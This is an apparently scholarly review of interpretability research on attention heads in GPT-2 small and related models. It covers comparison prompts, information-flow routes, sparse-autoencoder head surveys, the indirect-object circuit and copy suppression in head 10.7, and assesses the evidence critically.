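Even on a fixed template, whether a head appears important can depend on the comparison prompt. In these models, the activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position. If two prompts share their first ten tokens, every head has the same output in both prompts at those ten positions. Replacing one output with the other there has no effect, even if the model's prediction depends heavily on that output.

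In IOI, for example, Wang and colleagues' comparison prompts replace all three names, while Wu and colleagues replace only the last one, so "Mary and John went to the store. John gave" becomes "Mary and John went to the store. Charles gave". Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 act at the token after the first "John". What they do there can affect their scores with Wang and colleagues' comparison prompt, because the first "John" changes. With Wu and colleagues' prompt it contributes exactly zero, because the original and comparison prompts are identical up to that token. The heads could still get a nonzero score, but only from what they do later in the prompt.

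Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that their copying prompts have the same limit. Their comparison prompts change only the five repeated words at the end, so replacement directly affects only those positions. In the standard account of induction, however, the previous-token head's essential step happens at the first occurrence of the sequence. The previous-token heads in the common part must therefore have qualified because of something they do at the repeated words.

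Both kinds of comparison prompt are valid. Changing one name isolates the effect of the repetition, while changing all three also includes the effect of information the model stored about the names before the repetition.

### Measuring importance without a comparison prompt

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid replacement altogether. After an attention layer, the residual stream at a position is a vector y, the sum of the stream before the layer and one vector for each head and each token it reads from. Call these parts z₁, z₂ and so on. A part counts as important if it lies close to the total:

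proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Suppose the parts are (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (4, 2). The total has size 6. The first part is at distance 2 from the total, so its proximity is 6 − 2 = 4. The second is at distance 3, so its proximity is 3. The third is at distance 7, and because 6 − 7 is negative, the formula sets its proximity to 0. Dividing each proximity by their sum, 7, gives importances of 4/7, 3/7 and 0.

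The method finds a route by starting at the top of the stream at the final position and keeping every connection whose importance is above a threshold. It repeats this from each place it reaches, down to the input. Ferrando and Voita call a head active on a prompt if at least one of its connections is kept, and score it by the share of prompts on which it is active. The method needs only one run of the model. It took 5 seconds on fifty IOI prompts, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, the search method that Bayat Makou and colleagues used.

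The formula doesn't include the right answer, so it measures how much a head contributes to the stream, not how much it helps the prediction. A head that writes a small vector may determine whether the model predicts "Mary" or "John" and still score low. As the third part of the example shows, a head whose output points against the total scores zero even if removing it would change the answer. The scores therefore can't be used in place of ablation results.

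On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but also included several others that were active on almost every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then computed how often each head was active on comparison prompts with three different names, and subtracted these frequencies from the first set. This removed the extra heads, because they were just as active without a repeated name. A study that reports only the difference would therefore omit heads that the model uses on almost every IOI prompt.

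Previous-token heads were also active on both sets, and Ferrando and Voita conclude that they are not specific to IOI. That conclusion is reasonable for activity, but a head can be equally active on two prompts and write different things, such as "the word before this was John" on one and "the word before this was Charles" on the other. Replacing activations detects that difference, while subtracting frequencies does not. The same heads can therefore belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit and be generic in Ferrando and Voita's routes.

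### Year 00 and year 01

Ferrando and Voita use a second task, greater-than, to argue that results from comparison prompts are fragile. The model is given sentences like the earlier one about a war that began in 1741 and should complete them with a two-digit ending above 41. The usual comparison prompt changes the starting year to one that ends in 01, so almost any two-digit ending is correct.

Changing one digit of the comparison year changed which heads in GPT-2 small looked specific to the task. When the year ended in 01, head activity hardly changed, so subtraction left little that was specific to the task. When it ended in 00, the heads from the published greater-than circuit became less active and stood out in the difference.

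Ferrando and Voita explain this by saying that 01 still requires greater-than reasoning, since an ending of 00 would be wrong. This seems incomplete, because a war that began in 1700 must also end in a later year, so 00 still rules out one ending, compared with two for 01. The model may instead process round years differently, for example because "1700" is split into different tokens or appeared in different contexts in its training data. In that case, the 00 prompt would remove more than the comparison of numbers.

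The result also contradicts the original circuit less directly than they suggest. A head could attend to "01" as strongly as to "41" but pass on a different number, so its activity would stay the same while swapping its output would have a large effect. Showing that replacement results are equally sensitive would require repeating the replacement experiment with both years. The example does establish that "specific to greater-than" means specific relative to a chosen year.

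### General importance on web sentences

Finding the routes doesn't require a comparison prompt, so Ferrando and Voita could also find them for ordinary text. They ran Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web pages, and recorded the importance of every head at every token.

Almost all previous-token heads were by far the most important heads in their layers. The researchers call a head a previous-token head if, in at least 70 per cent of cases, more than half of its influence comes from the token just before. The heads they call subword-merging heads are in the lower layers and were among the most important there. When the model splits a word into several tokens, these heads bring information from the earlier pieces into the later ones.

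Even this general importance depends on the token. Subword-merging heads matter only at the later pieces of words. At the first full stop in a text, even one in an abbreviation such as "St.", nearly all heads and MLPs between the first few and last few layers contributed almost nothing. An average over C4 combines all these situations.

Ferrando and Voita then compared web text from C4 with narrower material, including code, other languages and arithmetic. The most important heads for addition were among the lowest-scoring heads on C4, and they differed from the important heads for code and for other languages. The important heads for addition and subtraction were mostly the same, but several were active for only one of the two.

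The low C4 scores may only reflect how rare sums are on web pages. Researchers would have to look at the places in C4 where a head is most active to tell whether it contributes heavily to each sum or is hardly used on web text.

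## What the heads of GPT-2 small do on web text

Averaging over web text hides some of what a head does, but researchers can find it by reading the passages in which the head is active. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small this way. Robert Krzyzanowski carried out the survey, reading the sparse autoencoder features that each head contributes to most and then describing the head.

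### Crediting a feature to a head

The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each of the model's 12 layers on activations from OpenWebText. At every token, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces a vector of 64 numbers, which a final matrix turns into the head's output to the residual stream. The autoencoder takes the 12 vectors joined end to end (768 numbers) and reconstructs them from about 20 or fewer active features. The autoencoders for most layers have 24,576 features, and those for layers 5 and 7 have twice as many.

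Each feature i has a decoder vector dᵢ, the 768 numbers that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction, in proportion to how active the feature is. This vector divides into 12 slices, one for each head. The longer a head's slice, the more credit the head gets:

credit of feature i to head k = ‖dᵢ,ₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢ,ⱼ‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The 12 credits of a feature add up to one, so if a feature is spread evenly over the layer, each head's credit is 0.083. Neuronpedia, an online library of features, lists one from layer 2 that belongs to no particular head, since its credits all lie between 0.07 and 0.10. For a feature in layer 7, head 7.9 has a credit of 0.49, about ten times the average for the other eleven heads.

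The credit depends only on the autoencoder's weights, so a feature active once in a million tokens can rank above one active in every paragraph. A high credit also does not mean the feature changes the model's predictions much. The survey can therefore show what kinds of work a head does on web text, but not how much each kind contributes to the head's overall effect.

For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest credit and looked at a dashboard for each one. The dashboard shows the OpenWebText passages where the feature is most active, random passages where it is less active, the earlier tokens the heads use to produce it, and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. For head 8.1, all ten features involved prepositions. For example, the head attends to an earlier "with" or "from" and makes the same preposition more likely to come next.

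Heads in the first four layers mostly had features for single tokens and short phrases. The features became more abstract up to layer 9, where one head had features for the wording of comparisons and ranges, such as "from X to" and "between". In the last layer, the features mostly concerned grammar and common word pairs. The descriptions agreed with earlier findings about induction, previous-token, duplicate-token and successor heads (which continue sequences such as numbers and dates). Krzyzanowski mostly did not know in advance which heads other researchers had studied, so this agreement is a fair test of the method.

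### Ten features per head

In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features shared a theme. Eight more heads had one theme with one or two exceptions, and four had exactly two themes. The other 118 heads were mixed. The researchers conclude that at least 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated functions. That figure includes the eight heads with exceptions, and it falls to 85 per cent if those exceptions are errors.

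The researchers call their figure a lower bound because one clearly unrelated feature is enough to show that a head does something else as well, but ten related features don't show that it has only one role. If a layer's features were divided equally among its heads, each head would have at least 2,048, although some of these would never be active. If a tenth of a head's features had nothing to do with its main theme, ten features drawn at random would still all fit the theme 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The top ten are not drawn at random, and they favour work that a head does alone over work that it shares with other heads, so an entire job could be missing from the list.

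The disproof has weak points too. An odd feature may come from the autoencoder rather than the head. When the researchers judged 30 random features per layer, they could explain 80 per cent on average, but only 60 per cent in layer 8. Deciding what counts as "unrelated" also takes judgement. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to a passage's subject and make words on that subject more likely. Krzyzanowski classed the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects are unrelated, but the paper acknowledges that it could be called a general context head.

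Luger and colleagues had the same difficulty in a larger model, with a head that used separate sets of features in different contexts but seemed to follow one pattern in all of them. They examined each head more closely, including why it attends where it does, but their paper describes only four heads. The survey covers a whole model but examines each head only briefly. I trust its broad conclusion, that most heads in GPT-2 small do more than one thing, more than the exact percentage.

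### The indirect-object heads

The paper describes what 14 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit do on web text. Most of these descriptions come from its list of notable heads, but those for heads 9.6 and 10.7 come from a separate account of groups of related features.

| Head | Label from the IOI templates | Main features on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous-token | previous-token features (all ten) |
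| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | variants of "of" (top six) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | repeated tokens (eight of ten) |
| 5.5 | Induction | induction |
| 6.9 | Induction | induction (all ten) |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | reasoning and justification, such as "for which" and "we believe" (eight of ten) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | predicting a name that appeared earlier |
| 9.9 | Name mover | copying, usually of names, with some induction |
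| 10.7 | Negative name mover | making earlier tokens less likely |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | specific concepts, such as actions involving eyes |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | physical or spatial properties, such as "up" and "hard" |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | copying numbers and completing web addresses |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | completing capital letters, with some tracking of context |

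The labels that describe a general operation match the features found on web text best. Wang and colleagues had also tested the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction labels on random tokens. Four of the five heads in the table with these labels have matching features. The exception, head 0.1, may still fit its label, because a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token could easily produce features for particular common tokens, and "of" is one of the most common.

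The label "name mover" also fits fairly well. The researchers sampled random features from the later layers and found many that predict a name from earlier in the text, with heads 9.9 and 9.6 contributing most. They suggest that such features could account for a surprisingly large part of what the late attention layers do. Head 10.7 is the top contributor to features that make earlier tokens less likely, which agrees with McDougall and colleagues' account of the head.

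The labels that rest mainly on IOI sentences fit web text less well. None of the descriptions of the five backup heads includes filling in for another head, and only those of 10.2 and 10.10 clearly involve copying. This supports the idea that the backup heads have a regular function on other text. The description of 10.6 involves official titles, which often come right before names, so the head may do something related to its IOI role, but the description is too short to tell.

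Another template task gives some support to the entries for 9.9 and 10.10. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) gave the model 800 prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", which it should continue with "L". They built the phrases from uncommon noun combinations so that the model could not have memorised the acronyms. To find the heads that supply the next letter, they changed the word that letter comes from and replaced each head's output with its output on the changed prompt. Four heads stood out for all three letters of the acronym: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4.

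Two of these letter-copying heads are in the IOI circuit, 9.9 as a name mover and 10.10 as a backup. The survey independently linked 10.10 to capital letters and found that nine of the ten features for 11.4 involved copying a single letter. It also describes 9.9 as "usually" copying names, which is compatible with it copying letters too. García-Carrasco and colleagues, working with acronyms, call 9.9 a "letter mover". In both templates, the head copies whatever is available. On web text it seems to copy names most often, but "copying head" would be a safer label than "name mover" or "letter mover".

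### Why the S-inhibition features may be missing

Head 7.9, an S-inhibition head, has the features that least match its label. On IOI sentences it helps steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, but eight of its ten leading features concern reasoning and justification. The other three S-inhibition heads are not in the list of notable heads. The researchers mention that some IOI heads had no features that reflected their role in the circuit, and suggest that IOI may not be those heads' main task.

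The autoencoders may also be at fault. The researchers ran IOI prompts through the model and replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The average logit difference hardly changed in layers 1 to 6, fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8, and rose in layers 9 to 11. But the KL divergence was also fairly high in layers 9 to 11, so the researchers think the reconstructions probably damaged the model there too, possibly by leaving out features of the negative name movers.

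All four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. If the autoencoders lose part of what these layers do on IOI prompts, the survey could miss the S-inhibition role even in a head that performs it often. However, the autoencoders learned from web text and have trouble learning features that are rarely active. The researchers suspect that the later layers use many rare features for individual names. The poor reconstruction could therefore be a sign that the S-inhibition role, or at least its use with particular names, is uncommon on web text. The data don't show which explanation is right.

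### What the features showed on IOI prompts

The reconstructions were good enough in layers 5 and 6, where the circuit's induction heads are, to study the signal that marks the repeated name's position. In layer 5, the researchers removed one feature at a time at the name's second mention. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. All three respond to a repeated token whose earlier copy came just before or just after "and".

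The researchers then compared this with Wang and colleagues' guess, the distance between the two mentions, without relying on the autoencoders. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention with outputs from other prompts. These prompts had different names and extra text at the start and between the mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93 per cent of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs counts as 0 per cent. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", about 44 per cent remained. Five other substitutes preserved between 29 per cent ("including") and 68 per cent ("plus").

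The signal therefore depends little on distance and heavily on the word "and", though some of it remains without that word. A related feature in layer 3 suggests what this mechanism is for on web text. Its strongest examples include repeated names and also repeated ordinary words, such as "extension" and "tablets", whose earlier copies stood next to "and" or "or". The heads seem to track which items in a text were part of a pair, and in the IOI templates that pair happens to be two people.

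The label "S-inhibition" is also incomplete on the templates themselves. The researchers followed the signal from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the name mover head 9.9, and measured how it changed 9.9's attention to the name after "and". The signal lowers attention to that name on ABBA prompts and raises it on BABA prompts, where the name is the right answer. So on half of the templates, head 8.6 at least partly promotes the right name instead of suppressing the wrong one. Eight pairs of features explained 62 per cent of the variance in these attention scores over 100 prompts.

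### Head 10.2

Head 10.2 is the survey's clearest example of a head with unrelated functions. Some of its leading features copy numbers. For example, an earlier caption reading "Image 2/8" makes the 8 in "Image 5/8" more likely. Others complete web addresses, especially the random-looking strings of letters and digits at the end of Twitter links.

The researchers confirmed both jobs without using the autoencoders. They wrote one set of prompts that each contain a noun and a digit, then filler text, then the same noun again, after which the model should repeat the digit. The second set consisted of shortened Twitter links with random endings, and they measured the loss on the tokens of the ending. On each set, they zeroed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Zeroing 10.2 raised the loss the most on both sets.

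Wang and colleagues had found a third behaviour on the IOI sentences, where head 10.2 attended equally to both names and copied both. Copying names and copying numbers could be the same function. Completing a link is harder to explain as copying, because a random ending does not appear earlier in the text. The head may only make link-like tokens more likely in general. Copying and completing links would then be enough to explain all three results.

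The test compares 10.2 only with the other heads in its layer, and it relies on zero ablation, which has the drawbacks described earlier. A more important limit is that the prompts are again templates. The survey's advantage was that it suggested both sets of prompts, which together show that 10.2 matters for both kinds of text. A researcher who had started from either set alone would have found an important head but described only part of what it does.

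The researchers also tried to confirm the descriptions of other heads on OpenWebText. They wrote simple detectors for the situations in which a head should matter, but report messier results. Their descriptions were often too broad at first. For example, a detector for "succession" picks out many passages where a head that only continues whole numbers does nothing. Switching to synthetic prompts helped. So for most of the 144 heads, the web-text description is a plausible reading of ten features, but it comes without a measurement of how well it predicts what the head does on new web text.

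### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a language model to describe every head in GPT-2 small and three other models as runnable code, which can be tested on any text. For each head, they summarised where it attends in passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The language model then wrote a Python function to predict the head's attention pattern from the text alone, and revised the function once, using examples of its best and worst predictions.

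To compare a predicted pattern with the real one, they divided the attention that the two share by the attention that appears in either:

match = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

The sums run over all pairs of tokens, and a perfect prediction scores 1. Hayes and colleagues then searched all the programs for the best match for each head. For 96 per cent of the heads in GPT-2, this was a program written for a different head. They report GPT-2's average match as 0.69 in one place and 0.61 in another.

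These scores are easier to reach than they may sound, because a substantial fraction of the heads in GPT-2 attend mostly to the first token of the text. Suppose a head does this at 95 of 100 positions and performs its main function at the other five. A program that always picks the first token would score 0.90, because it shares 95 of the 105 units of attention that appear in either pattern, yet it would miss that function. This score depends mostly on what the head does most often, whereas the survey does not account for how often a feature is active.

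Hayes and colleagues therefore also put the programs into the models, starting with the best matches. Each program replaces only a head's attention pattern. The OV circuit keeps its original weights, so the test does not explain what the head writes.

Replacing a quarter of the heads (36 in GPT-2) with programs raised perplexity on TinyStories by an average of 16 per cent at best, which is an increase in average loss of about 0.15 nats per token. Zeroing the same heads did more damage in GPT-2 at every level tested, so the programs capture something that the model uses. Programs from the wrong category were far worse than zeroing. They raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so attending to the wrong positions evidently does more harm than removing the head's output.

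The study tested the models on unseen tasks, using six sets of multiple-choice questions on science, everyday physics, social situations and similar subjects. Programs could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the models' heads without a significant drop in accuracy. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that the programs capture almost everything those heads do.

That conclusion is too strong, at least for GPT-2. Deleting the same heads had nearly the same effect on its accuracy as replacing them with programs, until about half of them were gone. If a model answers a set of questions equally well without a head, we can't use those questions to tell whether a program has captured what the head does. Hayes and colleagues note that, for the most removable heads, replacing the head with a program and deleting it are interchangeable on these tests.

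The perplexity result is better evidence, but it comes from TinyStories, the collection the programs were written for. Simple stories contain few captions with numbers and hardly any Twitter links, so a program could match head 10.2 closely on TinyStories and still miss both behaviors the survey found on web text.

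## Head 10.7: one role from template tasks to web text

Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the right name on IOI sentences. It also lowered the score of the correct next token on their repeated random sequences. Training adjusts every head to reduce the loss, so it would be surprising if a strong head only made predictions worse. McDougall and colleagues therefore studied what the head does across OpenWebText. They concluded that one operation, which they call copy suppression, explains most of the head's direct effect on web text and also its behaviour on the templates.

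### Suppressing a predicted repeat

Their standard example is the phrase "All's fair in love and war". Copy suppression at the word "and" has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. Here they favour "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier copy of that token.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the token's score. "Love" becomes less likely, which makes "war" more likely.

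Without the head, GPT-2 small predicts "love" again. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing named their blog post on the work, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, after this mistake.

These steps don't depend on names or on whether the predicted repeat is right. On an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score, though not by enough to change the model's answer. Suppressing the model's top prediction nearly always does harm on IOI sentences, because the right answer is always a name from earlier in the sentence, whereas many of the repeats predicted on web text are wrong.

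An example with invented numbers shows how this can lower the average loss. Suppose the earlier layers give a repeated word a probability of 60 per cent when it is right only 40 per cent of the time, and the head lowers that probability to 40 per cent. When the repeat is right, the loss rises by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 nats. When another word is right, that word's probability grows by half, and the loss falls by the same amount. The average change in loss is 0.4 × 0.41 − 0.6 × 0.41, or about −0.08 nats. On a template where the repeat is always right, the same action raises the loss by 0.41 nats every time.

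### The predictions the head improves most

McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head on OpenWebText and looked at the 5 per cent of predictions where it had helped most. These accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. In a sample of them, 80 per cent met three conditions:

- A token from earlier in the text was among the model's ten likeliest predictions just before the head. To read off these predictions, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at that point by the model's final matrix, a technique known as the logit lens.
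- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the wrong prediction is "Adobe" and the right one is "passwords". After "successfully stopped cocaine and", the wrong prediction is "cocaine" and the right one is "alcohol".

With about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, few would meet the last condition by chance. But the sample contains only predictions that the head improved, so it favours cases where the suppressed word was wrong. It also leaves out the other 95 per cent of predictions, which account for half of the head's benefit.

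### What the weights show

The head's weights can be tested without choosing any text. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token, and repeated this for every token in the vocabulary. They represented each token by its vector after the first MLP, much as Wang and colleagues had done for names. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head would suppress most. For 98.9 per cent, it was in the most suppressed 5 per cent of the vocabulary. The exceptions were largely function words, such as "of", "the" and "their".

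The result from the weights could still be misleading, since the model's actual vectors contain more than the identity of one token. The researchers therefore collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where the head's attention weight was above 10 per cent. In 78 per cent of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most, close to the figure from the weights.

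The head often suppresses a related form of the attended word more than the word itself. In 42 per cent of pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not first, and in 90 per cent of those cases the first token was a related form, such as a plural or capitalized version. In a passage about "America's private prisons", for example, the head suppresses "prison" after "the biggest private". Related words have similar vectors, which explains part of this effect, but the researchers think the similarity is too weak to explain all of it.

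To test the head's attention, they asked which token it would attend to if the model were predicting a given token. The query was the given token's output direction, which is the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's score. The keys were the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary after the first MLP. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own.

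This result could also occur if head 10.7 matched identical tokens, as a duplicate-token head does, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test with a query that represented the current token instead of the predicted one, and the matches became much worse. Duplicate-token head 3.0 showed the opposite pattern. Head 10.7 therefore attends to copies of the token the model is about to predict, as the second step of copy suppression requires.

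### Removing everything except copy suppression

The evidence so far shows that the head can suppress copying and often does. To find out how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

The researchers restricted the head's output, the weighted sum of vectors from the tokens it reads, in two ways:

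- **OV restriction.** From each token's vector, they kept only the part along that token's own output direction, and only if it lowered the token's score.
- **QK restriction.** They kept only the vectors from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model considered likeliest to come next, and replaced the other vectors with averages.

At "and" in the example, the vector from "love" remains because the model is predicting "love", but the vector's only possible effect now is to lower the score of "love".

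They then compared the restricted head with one whose direct effect they had mean-ablated entirely. Let D(restricted) and D(removed) be the average KL divergences, over OpenWebText, between the intact model's predictions and the predictions under each intervention. Then

effect explained = 1 − D(restricted) / D(removed)

The result is 100 per cent if the restrictions change nothing and 0 per cent if they do as much damage as removing the head's direct effect. For example, if removal caused an average divergence of 0.010 and the restrictions caused 0.0023, the effect explained would be 77 per cent. The table gives the actual results and variants from the appendices.

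| What remains of the head | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| OV restriction only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| QK restriction only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both, on the 1% of predictions most affected by removal | KL divergence | 88.1% |
| Both restrictions | average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | average size of the change in loss, up or down | 45% |
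| Attention recomputed from predicted tokens alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and adjustments for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

Most of the 23 per cent shortfall comes from the OV restriction, which reduces each vector of 768 numbers to a single number. The restriction also discards the suppression of words related to the attended token, except where their output directions overlap with that token's. So some of the shortfall is probably copy suppression in a looser sense.

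### What the 76.9 per cent leaves out

The figure shows only the head's direct effect on the output scores. This is reasonable for head 10.7 because removing its direct path raised the average loss by 0.0102 nats, while removing its paths through later components raised it by 0.0016. About half of that smaller effect runs through head 11.10, the other negative name mover. When 11.10 no longer receives 10.7's output, its input still contains a strong prediction of the repeated token, and it suppresses that prediction a second time.

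The QK restriction is also mild. Late in a text of 1,000 tokens, 5 per cent is about 50 tokens, and each keeps its attention weight from the intact model. The ablation therefore still relies on the intact head to determine when to attend and how strongly. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain precisely when copy suppression happens or how strong it is in different contexts.

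As the last two rows of the table show, the researchers recovered only 25 per cent of the effect when they recomputed the attention from the predicted tokens' output directions alone, without restricting what the head writes. Allowing for related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61 per cent. Something else in the residual stream evidently affects where the head attends, but they could not identify it. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they call this the project's main limitation and admit they had long believed that the predicted token's direction was the main input.

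They give two possible explanations for this gap. The head may have other important functions, or the recomputed attention may miss some cases of copy suppression. They looked at the 57 predictions out of 6,000 where the recomputed version differed most from the intact model. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalised word, a far higher share than such words make up in ordinary text. This favours the second explanation, since names and other capitalised words are natural targets for copying, but 57 cases is a small sample.

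The choice of measure also matters a lot. KL divergence mostly reflects tokens that already had a high probability. If the head doubles the probability of a rare word that turns out to be right, the loss falls noticeably but the divergence barely changes. The restricted head scores 82 per cent on the average change in loss, slightly better than on KL divergence. But errors in opposite directions cancel in that average. When changes are measured by size regardless of direction, the score drops to 45 per cent, though it is 73 per cent for the predictions where the loss changed most. Copy suppression therefore explains the head's large effects well, but explains its many small effects much less well.

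Many other heads in layers 9 to 11 also kept more than 50 per cent of their effect under the same kind of restrictions, so a high score does not by itself show that a head suppresses copying. Head 10.7 still scored highest, at 76.9 per cent, which supports the researchers' conclusion, but less strongly than if the other heads had scored near zero.

In the same experiments, a head's average effect was a poor guide to its effect on single predictions. Head 10.7 made almost as many predictions worse as better. Most other heads in layers 9 to 11 had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, and two heads, 8.10 and 9.5, were harmful on the majority but still helped on average. So even if a head is useful overall, a template on which it does harm may not be unusual.

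### The same head on other templates

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had described heads that do the reverse of induction. After "A B … A", they attend to B and make it less likely. Copy suppression would produce this behaviour, because induction heads will already have raised the score of B. To test this, McDougall and colleagues measured how strongly heads in several model families pushed against the right token on repeated random sequences and on IOI sentences. Among heads that did so on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 had the highest score on each. Someone who had studied only one of these tasks could easily have concluded that the head used a rule specific to that task. However, some heads in other models pushed against the right token on only one of the tasks, so opposing induction doesn't always come with copy suppression.

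On a third template, the head looked helpful. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied how models choose between a known fact and a false statement in the prompt, using prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the fact most. When the researchers increased the attention of such heads to the false answer, the model gave the true one more often.

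In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether these heads suppress falsehoods or suppress copying in general. They first repeated the original experiment on 10,000 prompts. GPT-2 gave the true answer 412 times when they left the two heads alone, and 5,274 times when they multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by ten. They also tried three frames for each of the two sentences, and multiplying the attention by five increased the number of true answers in all nine combinations.

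Campregher and colleagues then put the true answer in the prompt instead of the false one. True answers became steadily rarer as they strengthened the two heads, and fell below 70 per cent when they multiplied the attention by ten. Heads that suppressed only falsehoods should have made little difference here, and the researchers conclude that these heads suppress copies whether or not they are true. In the prompts with a false statement, the copied answer was always wrong, which made the suppression look like factual knowledge.

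Splitting the original prompts by whether the subject's name contained the true answer gave further support. It did in 62 per cent of them, so the answer was already in the prompt. With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71 per cent of these prompts but in only 23 per cent of the others, where it gave neither the true nor the false answer 45 per cent of the time. Suppressing the false answer allows another one to replace it, but the rest of the model has to supply that answer.

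The strength of the heads also varied with the kind of answer, such as a place, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2, each of the most influential heads favoured either the fact or the copied falsehood for every kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, heads 18.10 and 24.5 favoured the fact for some kinds and the falsehood for others. Their effects averaged 0.00 and 0.03 over the whole dataset, which would make them look unimportant, but the effect of 24.5 had a standard deviation of 0.78 across individual prompts. A head can therefore have opposite effects even on prompts from a single template.

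### Why removing name movers weakens suppression

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair on IOI sentences, since the negative heads have less to suppress without the name movers. To measure how large a part, McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and recorded the direct contribution of every later component to the logit difference, before (x) and after (y). The share of self-repair due to component c is

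share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers all components after the name movers. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39 per cent. *Mechanistic Tomography* found that the negative heads contributed more than the backup heads, but it compared only those two groups and used different sentences, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

The negative heads normally attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John". To check the cause, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name mover outputs that the negative heads receive with outputs from sentences with three different names. The difference in attention was then only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, so the preference for "Mary" comes from the name movers' output.

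Only part of that signal is the prediction of "Mary". The researchers split the name movers' output into the part along the output direction of "Mary" and the remainder, and found that the remainder had slightly more influence on where head 10.7 attends. The remainder is also the unexplained input that limited their account of the head on web text.

### Copy suppression in other models

McDougall and colleagues ran the attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model in the family. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most lowered the right name's score on IOI sentences. They also found weaker copy-suppressing heads in Pythia models. Llama 2 7B and 13B contain such heads too, but their direct effects on web text are much smaller. On IOI sentences, the Llama 2 heads no longer divided into some that raise the right name's score and others that lower it.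 The researchers suggest that models with more heads spread the work over more of them. They found no head in the larger models whose output was as easy to describe as that of 10.7.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that copy suppression helps with IOI. Both names already have high scores when the copy-suppressing heads act, and the heads lower the one that occurs more often, "John". Copy suppression has the opposite effect in GPT-2 small, where the name movers have already raised "Mary" above "John", so the heads lower "Mary". The same head operation can thus help or hurt on a template, depending on what the earlier layers predict.

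### Why such heads might form

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for the existence of copy-suppressing heads, all of them tentative:

- They may reduce overconfidence. Raising the probability of a token from 98 to 99 per cent saves almost nothing if the token is right and costs a lot if it is wrong.
- They may correct early layers that copy too readily. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, and a crude way to use this is to predict them again everywhere.
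- They may counteract a side effect of using one matrix for both input and output, which tends to make a model predict the current token again.

The researchers' measurements favour the first explanation but do not exclude the others. Most heads make the model's predictions more concentrated, while head 10.7 spreads them out more than any other. Removing its direct effect changes how well the model's stated probabilities match its actual success rate, enough to switch the whole model between slightly too confident and slightly too cautious on their measure. The third explanation can't be complete, because the Pythia models use separate matrices and still have copy-suppressing heads.

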